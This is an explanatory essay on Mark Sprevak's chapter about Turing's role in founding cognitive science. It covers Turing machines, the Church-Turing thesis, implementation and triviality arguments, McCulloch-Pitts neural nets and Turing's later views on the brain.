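# Mark Sprevak's "Turing's model of the mind"

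## What does Sprevak's chapter argue?

*Turing's model of the mind* is a chapter by the philosopher Mark Sprevak in *The Turing Guide*, a book about the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) that Oxford University Press published in 2017. Most people know Turing as a wartime codebreaker and a founder of artificial intelligence (AI). Sprevak argues that Turing also helped to found cognitive science, the study of the mechanisms that produce human thought and intelligent behaviour. In Sprevak's view, Turing did this by helping to make it possible to think of mental activity as computation.

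Sprevak is a philosopher of mind and science whose research focuses on the cognitive sciences, according to his University of Edinburgh profile. He also edited the book in which the chapter appears, *The Turing Guide*, with Jack Copeland, Jonathan Bowen and Robin Wilson. Schulte (2017), reviewing the book, counted forty-two articles by thirty-three contributors, in eight parts that run from biography to mathematics. The book is intended for general readers, according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work. Sprevak's contribution is chapter 26, the second of eight in the part on artificial intelligence and the mind.

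### A claim about the mind and a claim about history

*Turing's model of the mind* states a two-part thesis in its abstract and opening paragraphs. The first part is that the mind is "in some sense" a computer and that computation is essential to explaining how it works. The second is that Turing played a key role in developing this idea. Someone could accept the historical claim without accepting the theory of mind.

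Sprevak also makes the historical claim in both a modest and a stronger form. He writes that Turing's work "helped lay the foundation" for cognitive science, which is fairly modest. He also writes that the story shows how abstract work in mathematical logic can "spark a revolution in psychology". The logic is that of Turing's 1936 paper, which introduced the Turing machine, an abstract device that reads, writes and moves along a tape according to a finite table of rules. "Spark" makes the second claim causal, so supporting it would require showing that psychologists took the idea from Turing, either directly or through someone else.

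The modest version looks fairly safe. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind*, the idea that reasoning is a kind of computation is older than Turing, but the theory of computability, the invention of computers and the rise of cognitive science played a decisive part in turning it into a full theory. The causal version is harder to establish, and Sprevak himself calls the course of Turing's influence complex.

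### Building a mind and explaining one

Sprevak first separates AI from cognitive science, two fields that outsiders often treat as one. The aim of AI is to create an intelligent machine, and Turing was among the first to work on this, as early as 1941. The aim of cognitive science is to understand the mechanisms peculiar to human intelligence, which doesn't require building anything intelligent. Turing is much less famous for his part in cognitive science than for his part in AI, and Sprevak sets out to explain that lesser-known contribution.

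Chess illustrates the difference. A simple chess program gives each piece a value, looks ahead through a very large number of continuations, and picks the move that leads to the best total. Kjos-Hanssen (2018), a mathematician at the University of Hawaii, illustrates this approach in *Only Human*, a review of the book, with the rule that a rook is worth five points, and adds that a program that learns might discover that 4.9 works better. Winning is enough if the goal is to build a strong player, but not if the goal is to explain how people play chess. A human player examines few continuations and relies a good deal on recognising familiar positions, so a program could beat every human player and still be wrong as a theory of how they play.

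This affects what counts as evidence. The moves alone cannot show how a player chose them, since different procedures can produce the same move. A psychologist would want to know how long players take, which mistakes they make and what they remember of a position afterwards. Even that may not be enough. Sprevak (2010) warned in *Computation and cognitive science*, an introduction for specialists, that behaviour is often the only test available for a computational model in psychology, and that it mixes together many features of the person under study.

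The two fields have different aims, but a single piece of work can serve both. Kjos-Hanssen reports from the book's biographical chapters that Turing thought intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. If he meant this of people as well as machines, it is a hypothesis in cognitive science, and a program that plays chess by searching is a crude first test of it. This helps Sprevak's case because it means Turing could contribute to the science of the human mind without changing his profession or even his subject.

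### The trick and the machinery behind it

Sprevak then considers why human intelligence seems so hard to explain. People's abilities to reason, understand language, remember past events and come up with a joke appear miraculous, and it is hard to know where an explanation would start. *Turing's model of the mind* compares these abilities to a magic trick. The audience sees a miracle, but anyone who can see the pulleys and levers behind the stage understands how the trick works. In the same way, someone who knew the mechanisms that produce human intelligence would understand how it works.

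The comparison with stage magic fits the distinction between AI and cognitive science rather well. Two magicians can saw an assistant in half by different methods, and the audience can't tell which method either one uses. An AI researcher is like a magician who wants the effect and will use any method that produces it, while a cognitive scientist wants to know how one particular magician does the trick. The comparison assumes that there is a mechanism to find and that finding it leaves nothing unexplained. Many readers will accept this for reasoning or memory, which are things people do. But a reader who thinks conscious experience is more than what the mechanism does will want an argument, which the analogy doesn't provide.

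Sprevak raises a difficulty with looking for the mind's machinery in the brain. By his figures, the brain contains 100 billion neurons and around 100 trillion connections, but a complete wiring diagram would not, on its own, explain how a joke comes about. Similarly, an engineer could trace every transistor in a pocket calculator and still not understand it until she noticed that it adds numbers column by column and carries the ones. Computation supplies this kind of step-by-step description. A psychologist who thinks of the mind as computing can ask what steps it goes through without first knowing what each neuron contributes.

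When Sprevak surveyed this approach in 2010, its record was uneven. Computational models of vision and movement control had advanced quickly, but models of inductive inference and belief revision had made disappointingly slow progress beyond narrow sets of beliefs. Some philosophers took this to show a basic limit on computational explanation. Richard Samuels, one of the contributors whose work Sprevak was introducing, replied that rival approaches did no better with the same problems and that central thought is simply harder to test than perception. Whichever view is right, the pattern is a little awkward for the 2017 chapter, because the best evidence for the approach in 2010 came from abilities that are not peculiar to human intelligence, since other animals also see and move.

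### What it means to call the mind a computer

The computational theory of mind is the view that mental activity is, in some specified sense, computation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is a cluster of positions whose holders disagree about which kinds of computation explain human abilities and about how a computational model relates to a physical description of the same system. *Computational Theory of Mind*, a Cambridge University Press book, recommends the plural "computational theories of mind" for the same reason.

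All of these positions go beyond the weaker claim that computers can model the mind. A meteorologist's computer can model a storm, but no one concludes that the storm is computing anything. Similarly, a program might accurately predict a person's choices even if nothing in the person's head worked like the program. To explain a mind computationally is to claim that the mind itself carries out the computation and behaves as it does because of this. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses this contrast as the title of a 2007 paper, *Computational Modeling vs. Computational Explanation*. Sprevak's chapter concerns the stronger claim, since the "revolutionary" idea he says Turing contributed to is that mental activity *is* computation.

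The stronger idea needs an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system, such as a brain, and the computation it carries out. Sprevak wrote in 2010 that almost everyone accepts that the mind is in some sense like a computer, but that there was little consensus about what computation is or what it takes for a brain to implement one. His own view is that computation has to involve representation, meaning that the states of a computing system must stand for something. One of his arguments uses the logical operations AND and OR. Suppose an electrical component has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If a high voltage stands for "true" and a low one for "false", the component computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If a high voltage instead stands for "false" and a low one for "true", the same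 component, physically unchanged, computes OR, because its output is false only when both inputs are false. If Sprevak is right, a complete physical description of a brain would not be enough to determine which computation it performs. We would also need to know what its states represent.

Another objection, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists first, is that the theory may explain nothing. If the conditions for implementing a computation are loose enough, rocks and buckets of water meet them too, and saying that the brain computes says nothing special about brains. Whether the theory is informative therefore depends mostly on what "in some sense" means, a phrase that a general reader will pass over quickly.

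In a review of *The Turing Guide* that shares the book's title, Petrocelli (2018) credited Turing with maintaining that "mental activity is nothing other than computation". Sprevak is more careful in his abstract. He describes Turing as contributing to an idea, which a person can do without holding it in its final form, and he leaves room for different senses of "computer", whereas Petrocelli's "nothing other than" rules them out.

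### What the book leaves to other chapters, and what reviewers said

Sprevak says his chapter is about Turing's early attempts to understand the mind in terms of computation, and Turing's role in the beginnings of cognitive science. Other chapters in the book cover related topics that readers might expect to find here. Copeland explains the universal machine, a single Turing machine that can do the work of any other when given a description of it. Diane Proudfoot covers the Turing test, or imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, and she discusses Turing's concept of intelligence in a separate chapter. For Turing's contributions to AI, Sprevak refers readers to the chapters on Turing's ideas about networks of artificial neurons and "child machines" that learn. Sprevak also co-wrote a chapter near the end of the book, with Copeland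 and Oron Shagrir, on whether the whole universe is a computer.

Reviewers liked the book. In *The man behind the machine* (2018), Cerf doubted that a more complete book on Turing exists. In SIAM News' *Paying Tribute to Alan Turing's Life and Work* (2017), the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the book an important and valuable contribution, but complained that some of the essays are too worshipful. His main example is a long historical discussion of computation that leaves out Emil Post, who independently discovered essentially the same model as Turing's and published it six months later. Davis did not aim this complaint at Sprevak, but it bears on any claim about what a science owes to Turing. Psychology might have got its mathematical starting point from Post even without Turing's 1936 paper.

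Kjos-Hanssen made one critical remark about Sprevak's chapter. He thought it should have discussed finite automata, which he traces to a 1943 paper on nervous activity by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. He gives two sets of strings to show why this matters for the mind. The first contains 01, 0101, 010101 and so on. A string belongs if it starts with 0, ends with 1 and never has the same digit twice in a row. Checking this only requires remembering the last digit, however long the string is. The second set contains 01, 0011, 000111 and so on, where some number of zeros is followed by the same number of ones. Checking this requires counting the zeros, and no finite automaton can do that for strings of every length. Suppose it has ten states. Among the counts from one to eleven, at least two must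 leave it in the same state, say four zeros and nine. It will then respond identically to whatever follows, so if it accepts four zeros followed by four ones, it will also wrongly accept nine zeros followed by four ones.

Kjos-Hanssen concludes that there is a sense in which people can understand the first set but not the second, because for large enough numbers the count exceeds any memory, whether in the brain, in hardware or on paper. That seems too strong as a claim about understanding. Anyone who has followed the last paragraph understands the rule for the second set, even if they can't check very long strings. Every physical computer has the same limit, and people still call those machines computers. But the remark is fair as a comment on what the chapter might have included. Sprevak opens with the brain's neurons, and a brain without pencil and paper has a fixed amount of memory, which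 makes it look more like a finite automaton than a machine with an endless tape.

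## How does a Turing machine describe a person calculating, and what does it leave out?

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated, and according to *The Philosophy of Quantum Computing* (2021) the word generally kept that meaning until well into the 1960s. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) arrived at his machine by asking what such a person can do. The machine's endless tape stands for the person's supply of paper.

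Turing had a mathematical reason for asking. The *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem", is the question of whether there is a general procedure for telling if any given formula of formal logic is provable. One example would be enough to show that such a procedure exists, but Turing wanted to show that there is none, so he had to consider every possible procedure, including those nobody had thought of yet. He therefore looked for limits that apply to anyone who calculates by rule, whatever the rules are.

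### From the clerk to the machine

Turing pictures the clerk writing symbols on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book, and argues that one long strip of squares would do as well as a page. The clerk has a finite stock of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. She can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing's example is that nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk has to compare them figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil, which takes several steps.

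The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on what Turing calls her "state of mind", such as remembering that she has a 1 to carry. He assumes that only finitely many of these states matter, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike for her to tell apart. He adds that this limit makes little difference, because she can always write more down instead of keeping something complicated in her head. At each step she either changes one symbol or shifts her attention a short distance along the strip, and her state of mind may change too.

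Each of these limits becomes a part of the machine:

| The clerk | The machine |
|---|---|
| Squared paper in one long strip | A tape of squares |
| A finite stock of symbols | A finite alphabet |
| At most *B* squares in view at once | *B* scanned squares |
| One of finitely many states of mind | One of finitely many internal states |
| Changes one symbol at a time | Prints or erases one symbol at a time |
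| Shifts attention by at most *L* squares | Moves by at most *L* squares |

A finite table lists what the machine does for each combination of internal state and scanned symbols. Turing then points out that a simpler machine, which scans one square and moves one square at a time, can produce the same results. People now call this simpler machine a Turing machine.

Turing admitted that every argument of this kind is an appeal to intuition and so "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". Anyone can test his premise that the eye takes in only so many symbols at once by looking at a row of nines, but nobody has an independent way of counting states of mind. This matters less because his argument concerns only the states that affect the calculation. His premise that the clerk's state of mind and the symbols fix the next step is more a condition of the job than a finding about people, since a clerk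 who acts differently in the same situation has broken the rules. The model therefore leaves out boredom, slips and hunches.

### Writing the state of mind down

Turing seems to have been uneasy about relying on states of mind, because later in the paper he gives a version of the argument that doesn't use them. A clerk can always stop work, forget about it and come back later if she leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagines a clerk who works in such a "desultory manner" that she does only one step at each sitting. Her note must tell her how to carry out one step and how to write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then completely determine how far the calculation has got.

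A different clerk could do each step from the note the last one left, and the sum would still come out right even though nobody had followed it from beginning to end. This appeals to anyone who hopes to explain thinking mechanically, because it turns something private and mental into marks on paper. But it works only because Turing has already reduced the clerk's state of mind to its effect on the next step, so the note omits whatever else was going on in the clerk's head.

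### Adding 1 to 1011

A small example shows how little the clerk has to keep in mind. In binary notation the places count ones, twos, fours and eights, so 1011 is eight plus two plus one, or eleven. To add 1, the clerk starts at the right-hand digit in a state that we can call "carry" and follows this table:

| State | Symbol in view | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | Writes 0, moves one square left, stays in "carry" |
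| Carry | 0 | Writes 1 and stops |
| Carry | Blank | Writes 1 and stops |

The calculation takes three steps:

| Step | On the paper | Digit in view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | The last digit, a 1 | It becomes 0, and she moves left |
| 2 | 1010 | The third digit, a 1 | It becomes 0, and she moves left |
| 3 | 1000 | The second digit, a 0 | It becomes 1, and she stops |

The paper now reads 1100, which is eight plus four, or twelve. The rule for a blank covers numbers such as 111, where the clerk runs out of digits while she still has a 1 to carry. She writes the 1 in the empty square on the left and gets 1000.

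The same three lines work for a number with a million digits, because the paper holds the number and the clerk needs to remember only that she is carrying. Paper also solves the problem Kjos-Hanssen raised about strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s. A machine with a tape can repeatedly cross off one 0 and one 1 until it runs out of either, without holding the count in its internal state.

Unlike this machine, Turing's own machines never finish. The first in his paper prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving every other square empty for rough work. He was interested in numbers with endless decimals, such as π, so he counted a machine as successful only if it kept printing digits forever.

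### The universal machine

Unlike the adding table, which does one job, the universal machine does the job of any machine described on its tape. Turing wrote these descriptions by turning tables into strings of letters. The first line of his alternating machine's table becomes DADDCRDAA. DA stands for state 1, D for a blank square, DC for the symbol 0, R for a move to the right and DAA for state 2. The string means that in state 1, on a blank square, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state 2.

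The universal machine works through such a description much as a clerk would work through a rule book. On its tape it records the other machine's current situation, meaning the symbols on that machine's tape, the square it is scanning and its state. It marks the current state and symbol, compares them letter by letter with each instruction until it finds a match, and then writes out the situation that follows. It also prints any digit the other machine would have printed, then starts again. Its own table never changes, so to give it a different job, someone only has to change the description on the tape. A clerk who can follow any table she is given is universal in the same sense.

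Turing also replaced the letters with digits, so that every machine had a number. Suppose that some machine could determine, from any machine's number, whether that machine will go on printing digits for ever. Turing could then build another machine, H, that uses this test on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. When H finds the first machine that prints for ever, it works out and prints that machine's first digit. When it finds the second, it works out and prints that machine's second digit, and so on. Every test and every calculation comes to an end, so H prints for ever. But H eventually reaches its own number. To work out the digit it should print next, it must already have worked out that same digit, so it gets stuck. This contradicts the conclusion that H prints for ever, so the testing machine cannot exist. Turing then showed that a machine that solved the *Entscheidungsproblem* would provide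 such a test, so no machine can solve it.

### What the Church–Turing thesis does not say

That proof is about machines. To conclude that no clerk can solve the problem either, Turing needed the claim that his machines can calculate whatever a clerk can calculate by rule. This is the Church–Turing thesis, named also after the American logician Alonzo Church, who reached the same negative result a few months earlier by a different route. Calculating by rule means following what Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), calls an effective method. This is a finite list of exact instructions that gives the result in a finite number of steps, and that a person could carry out with pencil and paper and without insight or ingenuity.

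Nobody can prove the thesis the way Turing proved his theorem, because one side of it is an informal idea about people. But the evidence for it is very good. Logicians have found a Turing machine for every effective method they have examined. Attempts to define this informal idea precisely, some of which are very different from Turing's, have all picked out the same set of functions. Even so, Emil Post complained in 1936 that Church had presented a "working hypothesis", which needed continual checking, as a definition.

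In the 2002 revision of his entry, Copeland argued that many philosophers of mind had mistaken a thesis about clerks for a thesis about machines in general. He quotes Daniel Dennett as writing that Turing had proved that the universal machine can compute anything that a computer of any design can compute. Paul and Patricia Churchland went further and claimed that a standard digital computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". Turing proved something weaker, that the universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can compute, and he argued that this covers whatever a clerk can do by rule. A machine might have basic operations that no unaided person can perform, and the Church–Turing thesis does not cover such a machine.

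The mistake matters because it seems to commit anyone who thinks of the brain as a mechanism to one theory of the mind. If every possible mechanism were equivalent to some Turing machine, they would have to accept that a Turing machine could reproduce what the brain does. John Searle, a critic of the computational theory of mind, reasoned this way when he wrote that a digital computer can trivially simulate the brain. Copeland considers it an open empirical question whether any real machine can do something that no Turing machine can.

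He seems right about the logic, and the passages he quotes are hard to read any other way. But he doesn't identify a human ability that a Turing machine couldn't match. His argument removes a bad reason for believing the mind is a Turing machine and leaves open whether there are good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2023 revision still includes a warning to distinguish the original thesis from modern versions that extend it to physics and cognitive science.

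### Methods that no clerk could follow

Copeland's point concerns which functions a machine can compute, while Sprevak (2022) addresses how it computes them. In *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods*, he argues that a human clerk cannot carry out some methods of computing, even when she could reach the same result another way. His main examples come from quantum computing.

A standard puzzle from quantum computing shows how a quantum computer's method can differ from a clerk's. Suppose a rule turns each of the digits 0 and 1 into either 0 or 1, and the task is to find out whether the two results are the same. A clerk has to apply the rule twice, once to each digit. A quantum computer can prepare its input in a superposition, a physical state that combines 0 and 1, and find out whether the results match by applying the rule once, though it can't then recover what the two results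 were. The clerk can't put her pencil marks into a superposition. She could calculate on paper what the quantum computer would do, but that would be a different method.

Sprevak distinguishes methods by their complexity, which is how the time or memory a method needs grows with the size of the problem. He argues that two methods with different worst-case complexity are different methods. Some quantum methods have a complexity that no known effective method shares, so he concludes that some computational methods are not effective methods.

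The word "known" leaves open the possibility that someone will discover an equally fast method for clerks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* notes that there is no proof that quantum computers are superior in general. Sprevak's other consideration, that a person cannot perform some of the steps at will, looks stronger because it doesn't depend on speed. In *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (2000) predicted that quantum computers will prove theorems by methods that nobody could check step by step, because the written-out steps would fill the observable universe many times over. This prediction gives Sprevak's argument limited support, because an idealised clerk has unlimited paper and time, so length alone doesn't put a method beyond her.

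Sprevak uses the quantum cases to illustrate a much wider class of computations that a person could not imitate by following instructions. The brain might compute in such a way without being a quantum computer, and this possibility matters for the philosophy of mind. Several famous thought experiments, including Searle's Chinese room, imagine a person carrying out a mind's program by hand. Sprevak thinks we should not treat such arguments as valid, because they assume that a person could carry out any program.

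### Explaining the clerk or describing her work

Even for the clerk at her desk, we can still ask whether the machine explains what goes on in her mind. She could get from 1011 to 1100 by carrying, by converting the number to decimal and back, or by remembering the answer. As with the chess player's moves, we can't tell from the answer alone which method she used.

The three-line table makes testable predictions. It takes one step for 1010, three for 1011 and four for 0111. A person who follows it should be slowest on 0111, and when she goes wrong she may well drop a carry, turning 1011 into 1010. Someone who has memorised the answers has no reason to show this pattern. If her times and mistakes fitted the table, they would be some evidence that it describes her thinking and not just her results. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because another procedure might also take longer on the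 same numbers.

Turing did not need such evidence, because his proof only requires the machine to produce the same sequence of figures as the clerk. His first machine follows her step by step, with an internal state for each of her states of mind. He then replaces it with a simpler machine, which has to examine one by one the squares that she takes in at a glance. The standard Turing machine is therefore a poorer model of the clerk's psychology than his first one.

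He also takes for granted that the clerk can recognise a symbol and understand an instruction. A psychologist would want to explain both, but every model leaves something out. In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, a comment on Mazviita Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted*, Sprevak agrees with her that a simple model that is good enough for a particular purpose is often better than one that tries to include every detail. Turing's purpose was to find the limits of calculation by rule, and for that he didn't need to explain how the clerk recognises a symbol.

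### Could a rock add 1 to 1011?

Anyone who claims that a brain computes, rather than that a computer can model it, has to say when a physical object carries out a computation. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) discusses one answer, which he calls the simple mapping account. On this account, an object carries out a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that, whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the object goes between the corresponding physical states.

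This is far too easy to satisfy. The clerk's calculation passes through four situations: the starting position and the results of the three steps. We could note the temperature of a rock warming in the morning sun at nine, ten, eleven and twelve o'clock, and pair the nine o'clock temperature with the starting position, the ten o'clock temperature with the result of the first step, and so on. The rock goes through its temperatures in the right order, so by this account it has added 1 to 1011, and with a different pairing it has done a different sum.

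As Shagrir explains, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any physical system that meets some minimal conditions implements every finite automaton. Ian Hinckfuss made an earlier version of the argument in the 1970s. He pointed out that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being if its states are classified in a suitable way. If implementing the right computation were enough to have a mind, the bucket would have a mind.

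An obvious reply is that the rock only appears to add because we chose the pairing to suit a single calculation. If the number had been 1010, the clerk would have stopped after one step, but the rock would have kept warming as before. David Chalmers sets this kind of requirement in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, where he says that a system implements a computation if its *causal* structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. A list of temperatures isn't enough. Some part of the object must play the role of the digit in view, and changing that part must change what happens next, but the rock has no such part.

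Chalmers's account deals well with the rock, but critics doubt that it solves the whole problem. Sprevak argued that it isn't general enough, leaves some key relations unclear and doesn't ultimately block the triviality arguments. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, suggested that even the stricter theories are consistent with a weaker version of the triviality result. One physical system could implement several complex automata at once, and if a computation is enough for a mind, that system might have several minds.

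In *The Routledge Handbook of the Computational Mind*, which he edited with Matteo Colombo, Sprevak argues that the triviality arguments succeed against the simple mapping account, and that each stricter theory avoids them only by taking on other drawbacks. Downey reports in a review of the handbook that Sprevak still thinks it useful to try to answer the arguments, because the attempts have produced good accounts of implementation. Sprevak recommends keeping several of these accounts and choosing between them according to context. That seems looser than his 2010 position that computation has to involve representation.

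*Computational implementation* (Ritchie and Piccinini 2018), the next chapter of the handbook, starts from the ordinary view that digital computers compute, minds perhaps do and rocks don't. On Piccinini's own theory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, a system computes only if it is a mechanism with parts organised to manipulate physical properties step by step, and the brain must have this manipulation as one of its biological functions. A rock has no parts with such a function. The theory also gives neuroscientists something to look for, because a computational account of the mind would be wrong if the brain had no parts that worked as the account required.

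The human clerk easily passes all of these tests. She would have treated 1010 differently, her marks stand for numbers, and her job is to add. If anyone doubts which rules she is following, she can show them her note of instructions. A neuroscientist has no such note for the brain and has to work out both the symbols and the rules from what the neurons do.

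## Did cognitive science get the idea of the mind as a computer from Turing?

The neurophysiologist and psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts were the first to try this with Turing's mathematics, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They published it seven years after Turing's paper on calculation and four years before he described the brain as a digital computing machine in a London lecture.

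Given these dates, what Turing believed about the mind is a separate question from what other people took from him. A scientist could use his definition of computation without knowing what he thought about brains.

### A neuron as a logic gate

McCulloch and Pitts drastically simplified the neuron to a unit that either fires or stays silent. It fires if the number of signals reaching it at the same time meets a fixed threshold, but a single inhibitory signal always stops it. Signals take one time step to pass from one neuron to the next, and the wiring stays fixed. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real brains break some of these rules, but they argued that a net of their simple neurons could match the behaviour of a net with weaker inhibition or changing connections.

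Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and a threshold of two. If A and B both fire, two signals arrive and the neuron fires one step later. If only one of them fires, it stays silent. The neuron therefore fires exactly when the statement "A fired and B fired" is true, so it works as what engineers now call a logic gate. Changing the threshold, or making B inhibitory, gives a different gate:

| A | B | Threshold 2: "A and B" | Threshold 1: "A or B" | Threshold 1, B inhibitory: "A and not B" |
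|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Silent | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires | Silent |

The output of one neuron can be the input to another, so a net can test for much more complicated conditions. McCulloch and Pitts used the example of an illusion in which someone who touches a cold object for a moment feels warmth, but someone who keeps touching it feels only cold. In their net, the neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor in the skin has fired twice in a row. The neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor has fired, or if the cold receptor has fired once and then stopped.

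They didn't claim that the nervous system is wired this way, and they pointed out that other nets could produce the same illusion. Their formula also implies, though they don't mention it, that even a long cold touch should end with a brief feeling of warmth, because the cold receptor always stops firing eventually. The example shows how neurons *could* produce an illusion but doesn't explain how they actually do.

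Some nets contain loops. If a neuron's signal travels round a loop and sets the same neuron off again, the firing can continue after the stimulus has gone. The net then has a simple memory, which records that something happened but not when.

### What McCulloch and Pitts took from Turing

McCulloch and Pitts mention Turing in only one passage, near the end of their paper. They write that a net with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without the tape, it can compute only some of them. A net with a fixed number of neurons has a fixed number of firing patterns, so it has the same limit on counting that Kjos-Hanssen illustrated with his strings of zeros and ones.

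McCulloch and Pitts called these results "easily shown" and gave no proof. Piccinini (2004) points out in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* that people have often credited them with proving that their nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. McCulloch himself spread this claim. The mathematician Stephen Kleene later worked out what the nets can actually do, and his work led to the modern idea of a finite automaton.

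In the same passage, McCulloch and Pitts also made a new claim about people, that a Turing machine can compute any number an organism can. They said that their nets therefore gave a "psychological justification" for Turing's definition of computability, which he had defended by appealing to the clerk. According to Piccinini, this changed the Church–Turing thesis from a claim about calculating by rule into a claim about what brains can do, and many later writers thought the new version had been mathematically proven. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, argues that the misreading of Turing he found among philosophers spread to cognitive science too. If Piccinini and Copeland are right, some of what cognitive science took from Turing was a claim he never made.

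McCulloch had much of his theory before he read Turing. In the 1920s, by his own later account, he imagined tiny mental events called "psychons", each of which either happens or doesn't. In 1929 it occurred to him that these might be the impulses of neurons, and that neurons might therefore carry out logical inferences. Pitts had already worked on the mathematics of neuron networks with Nicolas Rashevsky's group of biophysicists in Chicago. The reference list of their joint paper contains three works of logic, none by Turing.

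However, McCulloch said in 1948 that reading Turing's paper had led him in the "right direction", and that he and Pitts thought they were "treating the brain as a Turing machine". This is good evidence that Turing influenced him, though McCulloch was not always consistent about the history of his ideas. He seems to have owed Turing the claim that neurons perform *computation* in a precise mathematical sense, with known limits, but the idea that neurons do logic was his own.

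Piccinini concludes that McCulloch and Pitts, not Turing, produced the first modern computational theory of mind. By "modern" he means that the theory uses Turing's mathematical notion of computation. He therefore excludes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose theory appeared at about the same time but used only an informal notion of computation. Piccinini's definition makes Turing's work part of the theory's foundation, which agrees with Sprevak's more modest claims. But Piccinini disagrees with people who credit Turing with the theory itself, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

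### The untrained brain

Turing himself wrote about networks of neurons in a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery". Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif (2024), in *Was Turing a (Computational) Mechanist?*, describe how these networks work. Each unit has two inputs and one output, and all the units send their pulses in step. A unit sends 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise sends 1. This one kind of unit is enough to build every logic gate. Sending the same signal to both inputs reverses it, which gives "not". Using a second unit to reverse the output of the first gives "and".

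Turing imagined a network of such units wired together at random, which he called an unorganised machine. A trainer could switch particular connections on or off until the network did something useful. Turing suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an unorganised machine, and that training organises it, perhaps into something like a universal machine. This hypothesis is about people, so by Sprevak's distinction it belongs to cognitive science as well as AI.

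Turing made the change in the network the centre of his account of learning. McCulloch and Pitts had instead replaced a net that learns with a fixed net that behaves the same way, though they cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

He also thought that training alone would not make a machine intelligent. Training could give it "discipline", the ability to follow any instructions, as a universal machine does. The machine would also need "initiative", which Turing connected with searching for solutions. It might search by reasoning about a problem, by random trial and error in its own connections, or by learning from people. A clerk who follows her rules perfectly has discipline but no initiative, so Turing was not proposing that the mind is simply a clerk.

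Piccinini says that Turing made only passing remarks about the brain and never developed a computational theory of thinking. The first claim seems to understate the 1948 report a little, since it contains a worked-out model of neurons and a proposal for training them. The second seems right, because Turing didn't use the model to explain any particular human ability, even one as small as the illusion of warmth. Few people could have learned from the report at the time, because it wasn't published until 1968, according to Gonçalves's *Machines will think* (2020). By then, psychologists had been comparing minds with computers for years.

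### Could a computer imitate a brain?

Turing put his case to a wider audience on BBC radio. Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, then any digital computer does. The argument has three premises:

1. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine of a very wide class.
2. The brain is a machine of that class.
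3. A machine that imitates a brain well enough deserves to be called a brain.

The first premise comes from Turing's universal machine of 1936. Turing limited the premise to machines whose behaviour someone could in principle predict by calculation, so he didn't make the mistake that Copeland attributes to later philosophers. He also thought that, in practice, the computers of 1951 probably didn't have enough storage.

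Turing was much less sure of the second premise. Nobody knew how to calculate what a brain would do next, and he told his listeners that the physicist Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics made this impossible even in theory. Turing's own view had once been close to Eddington's. In an unpublished essay of 1932, which Stacewicz and colleagues quote, he wrote that we have a will that can determine the action of atoms in some part of the brain. By 1951 he was looking for ways round the problem. He said that a machine that imitates a brain must seem to have free will, and that one way to achieve this would be to make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium.

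Turing also changed his mind about what kind of machine the brain is, as Piccinini describes in *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* on The Brains Blog. In 1947 Turing implied that brains are digital. In 1948 he thought they were probably continuous, meaning their states vary smoothly, although he found them very similar to much digital machinery. By 1950 he was certain that the nervous system does not work in separate steps. A digital computer might still imitate a continuous brain closely enough for most purposes, but it would do so by different means.

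The third premise is partly a decision about how to use the word "brain". Even if we accept it, the conclusion is only that a suitable computer could count as a brain. Someone who holds the computational theory of mind needs the converse, that a brain is already a kind of computer. Turing doesn't argue for that in the broadcast, and his doubts about whether the brain is digital make it hard to interpret him as claiming it.

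### What Turing believed

Scholars disagree about how far Turing's belief in machines went. Stacewicz and colleagues think he used mechanism as a method, explaining things by breaking them into interacting parts and describing the parts mathematically, without taking a position on what minds ultimately are. One of their reasons is that he spoke in 1951 of *imitating* a brain, which suggests to them that he thought of the brain as a machine only metaphorically.

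That is weak evidence, because a universal machine also "imitates" things that are literally machines. Stacewicz and colleagues are also not quite consistent. They call Turing agnostic, but conclude it is more tenable that he believed in both material and mental substances, which is a definite view about what minds are.

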